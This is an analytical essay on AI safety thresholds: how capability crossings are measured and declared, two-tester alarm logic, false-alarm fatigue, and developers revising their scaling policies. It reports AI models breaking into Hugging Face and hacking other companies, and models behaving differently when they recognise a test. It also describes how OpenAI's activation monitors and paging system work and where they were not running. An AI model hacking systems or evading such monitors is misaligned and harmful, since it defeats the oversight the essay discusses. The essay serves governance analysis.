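Uncertainty about where a model stands now is a bigger problem than uncertainty about the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with different treatments of the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the measured task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's rate, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of growth, nearly all of the six months set aside for the safeguards.

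Real work may also differ from the test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or almost two years at METR's rate, so a rule based on the test tasks would trigger that much earlier than one based on the companies' own work. Neither rule is the obvious choice, because an attacker may need a model to do only the kind of tidy, checkable task that models do best.

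Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a safety margin of this kind. It committed the company to testing its models early enough to leave a sixfold gap in effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms) before they reached a dangerous level. In Anthropic's illustrative example, effective computing grows ninefold a year, so the margin would last about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, or 81-fold a year, the margin would last about five months. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024. One set of its tests had not been designed to establish the margin, and Anthropic (2026) says in its log of revisions that it couldn't confidently predict a margin with its techniques.

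Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's task set contains relatively few tasks that the newest models can't do. Even a margin that nobody can measure accurately is better than none, provided it is wide enough to cover the measurement error.

### Who declares a crossing

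Developers see the evidence first and lose the most by acting on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets company leaders reject the advice of the internal Safety Advisory Group, with a board committee overseeing their decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

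Outside evaluators are under less pressure of this kind. Anthropic's current policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, gives them a nearly complete version of the risk report, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But it guarantees such a review only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and has also cut important information from the public report. So if the company wrongly concludes that a model has not crossed the threshold, a review that might catch the mistake is not guaranteed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can still request a review.

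The draft bill would close this gap by having evaluators registered with the Commerce Department examine developers periodically, whether or not anyone had declared a crossing. Evaluators would have to report a dangerous finding within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment didn't affect the evaluators' independence. That condition is hard to enforce, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks.

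SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check what they say, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer. The law aims to produce evidence for later rules, since acting too early could entrench bad policy and acting too late could leave people exposed. Such a law is useful for improving warning signals, but it doesn't stop anything when a threshold is crossed.

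Independent evaluation is of little use without access. Irregular's weaker results for Astra came from tests without access to the public internet, and Anthropic's redactions hid most of METR's best evidence from readers. An evaluator needs the least restricted version of the model, enough computing power to bring out its full ability, and the right to publish at least a verdict when the evidence must stay secret.

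If a developer and an outside evaluator both test each model, somebody has to decide what happens when they disagree. Take the same 1,000 models and two tests, each as accurate as before, whose errors are independent:

| Results | Crossed | Not crossed | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alarm | 81 | 36 | 69% |
| Only one raises an alarm | 18 | 288 | 5.9% |
| Neither raises an alarm | 1 | 576 | 0.2% |

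The middle row has 16 harmless models for every dangerous one. If a miss does more than 16 times as much harm as a false alarm, an alarm from one tester should be enough. If it does less than that, both testers should have to agree. For severe dangers, this supports letting either tester raise the alarm alone.

It is optimistic to assume that the two testers' errors are independent. If both use the same saturated questions, or if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, the testers will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second result adds little evidence.

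### What follows an alarm

Each action has its own cut-off. Pausing one training run for an hour does little harm, so a small chance of danger justifies it, while cancelling a product needs much stronger evidence. A two-stage rule takes minor, reversible steps after the first alarm and major ones only if a second test is also positive. In the example, the chance of a crossing is 33% after the first alarm, then rises to 69% if the second test is positive or falls to 5.9% if it is negative. OpenAI handled Astra in roughly this way, moving from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating in 25 days.

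OpenAI also uses a staged warning system that works on a scale of minutes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small unit of text). They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

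OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal uses it considered riskiest, so when it underestimated the danger, it also lacked the monitoring that could have corrected the estimate. It now monitors all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This takes about a fifth as much computing as the activity being monitored, but OpenAI no longer has to guess correctly beforehand which of that activity is risky.

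False alarms also burden users. Axios reported that two days before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT may ask the user to review a flagged action, but when software calls the model directly, the task ends.

The second stage can also take too long. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to test whether its models help novices in biology, but says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A two-stage rule therefore needs a deadline, with the stricter steps taking effect if the second test is still inconclusive by then. Otherwise a developer could stay at the first stage for as long as the question remained hard to answer.

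### Whether an alarm would persuade anyone

All of this assumes that people will act on a signal. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no signal about AGI will make them act. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored it.

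Yudkowsky concluded that although smoke is already evidence of a fire, an alarm makes it common knowledge that there may be one, so people can leave without looking foolish. He thought AGI would have no equivalent. Experts, sometimes including the inventors themselves, have often believed an invention was decades away shortly before it arrived. He expected that AGI researchers would still see mostly the difficulties until very late, and that people could always say AGI was far off despite impressive results. Anyone who waited for concern to become respectable would therefore wait too long.

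Katja Grace replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that fear of embarrassment explains as much of people's inaction as he supposed. Real fire alarms also provide evidence of fire, and people often ignore them. Groups regularly respond to dangers that have no alarm, as evidence builds up and ordinary discussion makes concern acceptable. She also thought it misleading to divide time into a period before the alarm, when nobody can act, and a period after it, when everybody does. Weaker signals can lead some people to act, and others may follow their example.

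The record since then gives each of them some support. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, which Yudkowsky had thought impossible. It now says that this mostly didn't happen, partly because models came close enough to the thresholds that it was unclear whether they had crossed them. Declarations of AGI led to arguments about definitions. On the other side, actual incidents were more persuasive than any test score. OpenAI paused training within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, and several US politicians proposed new rules after agents had hacked other companies.

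Yudkowsky is probably right that no signal will convince everyone. But a trigger doesn't have to, because the people who agree to it decide what they will do before they have to give anything up. Later, they need to agree only that the signal has appeared. Getting them to keep the agreement is a separate and harder problem.

### What false alarms do to trust

A low cut-off produces many false alarms, and people may start ignoring the warnings. Tornado warnings offer the best evidence on this because the United States issues them often and about three quarters are false alarms, close to the two thirds in the example above.

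Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported that, in surveys of more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern states, the actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether people took shelter. Residents also believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. The first result deserves somewhat more weight because it is based on casualties in real tornadoes rather than on what people say they do. But areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the comparison missed.

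If false alarms do make people less likely to respond to later warnings, that effect should count as part of the harm a false alarm does. Suppose each one makes people 5% less likely to respond to the next real crossing (an invented figure). If a miss does ten units of harm, this adds half a unit to the harm of a false alarm, and the cut-off for acting rises from 9% to 13%. The 33% probability of a real crossing after an alarm is still well above the cut-off, but the 10% probability before any test is now below it, so acting without a test is no longer worthwhile. Fatigue is therefore a reason to test before warning people, but only a weak reason to ignore a test that raises an alarm.

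A warning may also work better if it states a probability. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants received advice each night on whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They followed the advice less when it had often been wrong, but they trusted it more and made better decisions when it included the probability of frost. A developer that announces a 30% chance of a threshold crossing isn't proved wrong if there turns out to be none.

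People find out by morning whether a tornado warning was right, but four of the five declarations of AI danger in the count are still unresolved. This makes it hard for developers to earn trust through a record of correct warnings, and hard for critics to show that the warnings were false. Karnofsky expects that if one company slowed down on such evidence, others would mostly see it as "crying wolf".

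### Changing the rules near the limit

Developers have changed their frameworks repeatedly, often shortly before or after a model came close to a limit.

| Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic drops its sixfold margin and its fixed tests | Its methods could not establish the margin reliably |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic stops requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | It releases its first ASL-3 model eight days later |
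| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause and replaces its thresholds for AI research | Two weeks earlier it had called one of them increasingly difficult to rule out |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic specifies that AI progress must actually speed up, even if it would be much slower without AI | In November METR finds it plausible that the models have crossed an early warning threshold |
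| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI extends its monitoring and announces a revision of its framework | Astra may be Critical, and other models have broken into Hugging Face |

OpenAI's change made its rules stricter. Most of Anthropic's made a requirement looser or more flexible, though the February version also introduced regular risk reports covering some unreleased models. The companies gave a reason for each change. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic argued that the main danger came from many users getting around the safeguards rather than from the few employees able to steal a model.

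Karnofsky makes the fullest case for revising commitments. He thinks a good commitment sets an ambitious but achievable target. The ASL-3 target of blocking help with weapons did this, and it got many departments to cooperate on something they might otherwise have neglected. The next level seemed to require protection against government-backed thieves, which he thought impossible in the time available without stopping development, perhaps for years. Stopping alone would have let less careful companies take the lead. He argues that an unreachable target also distorted the company's judgement of its own models, since an honest answer could have been ruinous. He had pushed for the change for about a year, so he wasn't reacting to one awkward test result.

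The case against the change is mainly about trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that announcing it openly was better than quietly breaking the policy later. But people had relied on the old commitments when deciding whether to support or work for Anthropic. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. If a commitment lasts only until it becomes hard to keep, other companies and governments have less reason to make or believe one. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable, but that Anthropic should still answer for having published it.

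Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, viewed the new policy negatively at first but became more favourable. They point out that the old policy already contained an escape clause, and that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard then in use. Keeping the old policy's promise to pause and later invoking the clause would have encouraged the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. They worry more that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks could copy the weaker commitments without the reports that the new policy introduced.

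The argument for dropping a promise that nobody expected Anthropic to keep is convincing, but it doesn't justify every change made at the same time. When a company corrects a faulty measurement and also softens what happens after a model crosses a threshold, it is hard for outsiders to tell which change it needed. Anthropic's board must consult the trust and approve changes, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It would help to give a few months' notice, and to publish whether each new model crosses the threshold under both the old and the new wording. Anthropic came close to the latter in February, when it stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old research threshold, which it replaced two weeks later.

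### Lifting a precaution

Rules usually give more detail about when a precaution begins than about when it ends. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Without stated conditions for ending it, such a precaution can continue indefinitely or be dropped because someone finds it inconvenient.

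A developer can use the cut-off formula to decide when to lift a precaution. In the example, if a second, independent test finds no crossing, the chance of one falls from 33% to 5.9%. That is low enough to lift the precaution if a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If it does 100 times as much, the cut-off is about 1%, and the developer needs another such result, which lowers the chance to 0.8%. A precaution can also stop working while the danger remains. Withholding a model protects nobody once anyone can download an equally capable one, as happened with GPT-2.

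The other way to end a pause is to make the safeguards good enough. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed its paused research one workload at a time, giving priority to safety research, and let each workload resume only under the new security controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, although the evidence that Astra was dangerous had become stronger.
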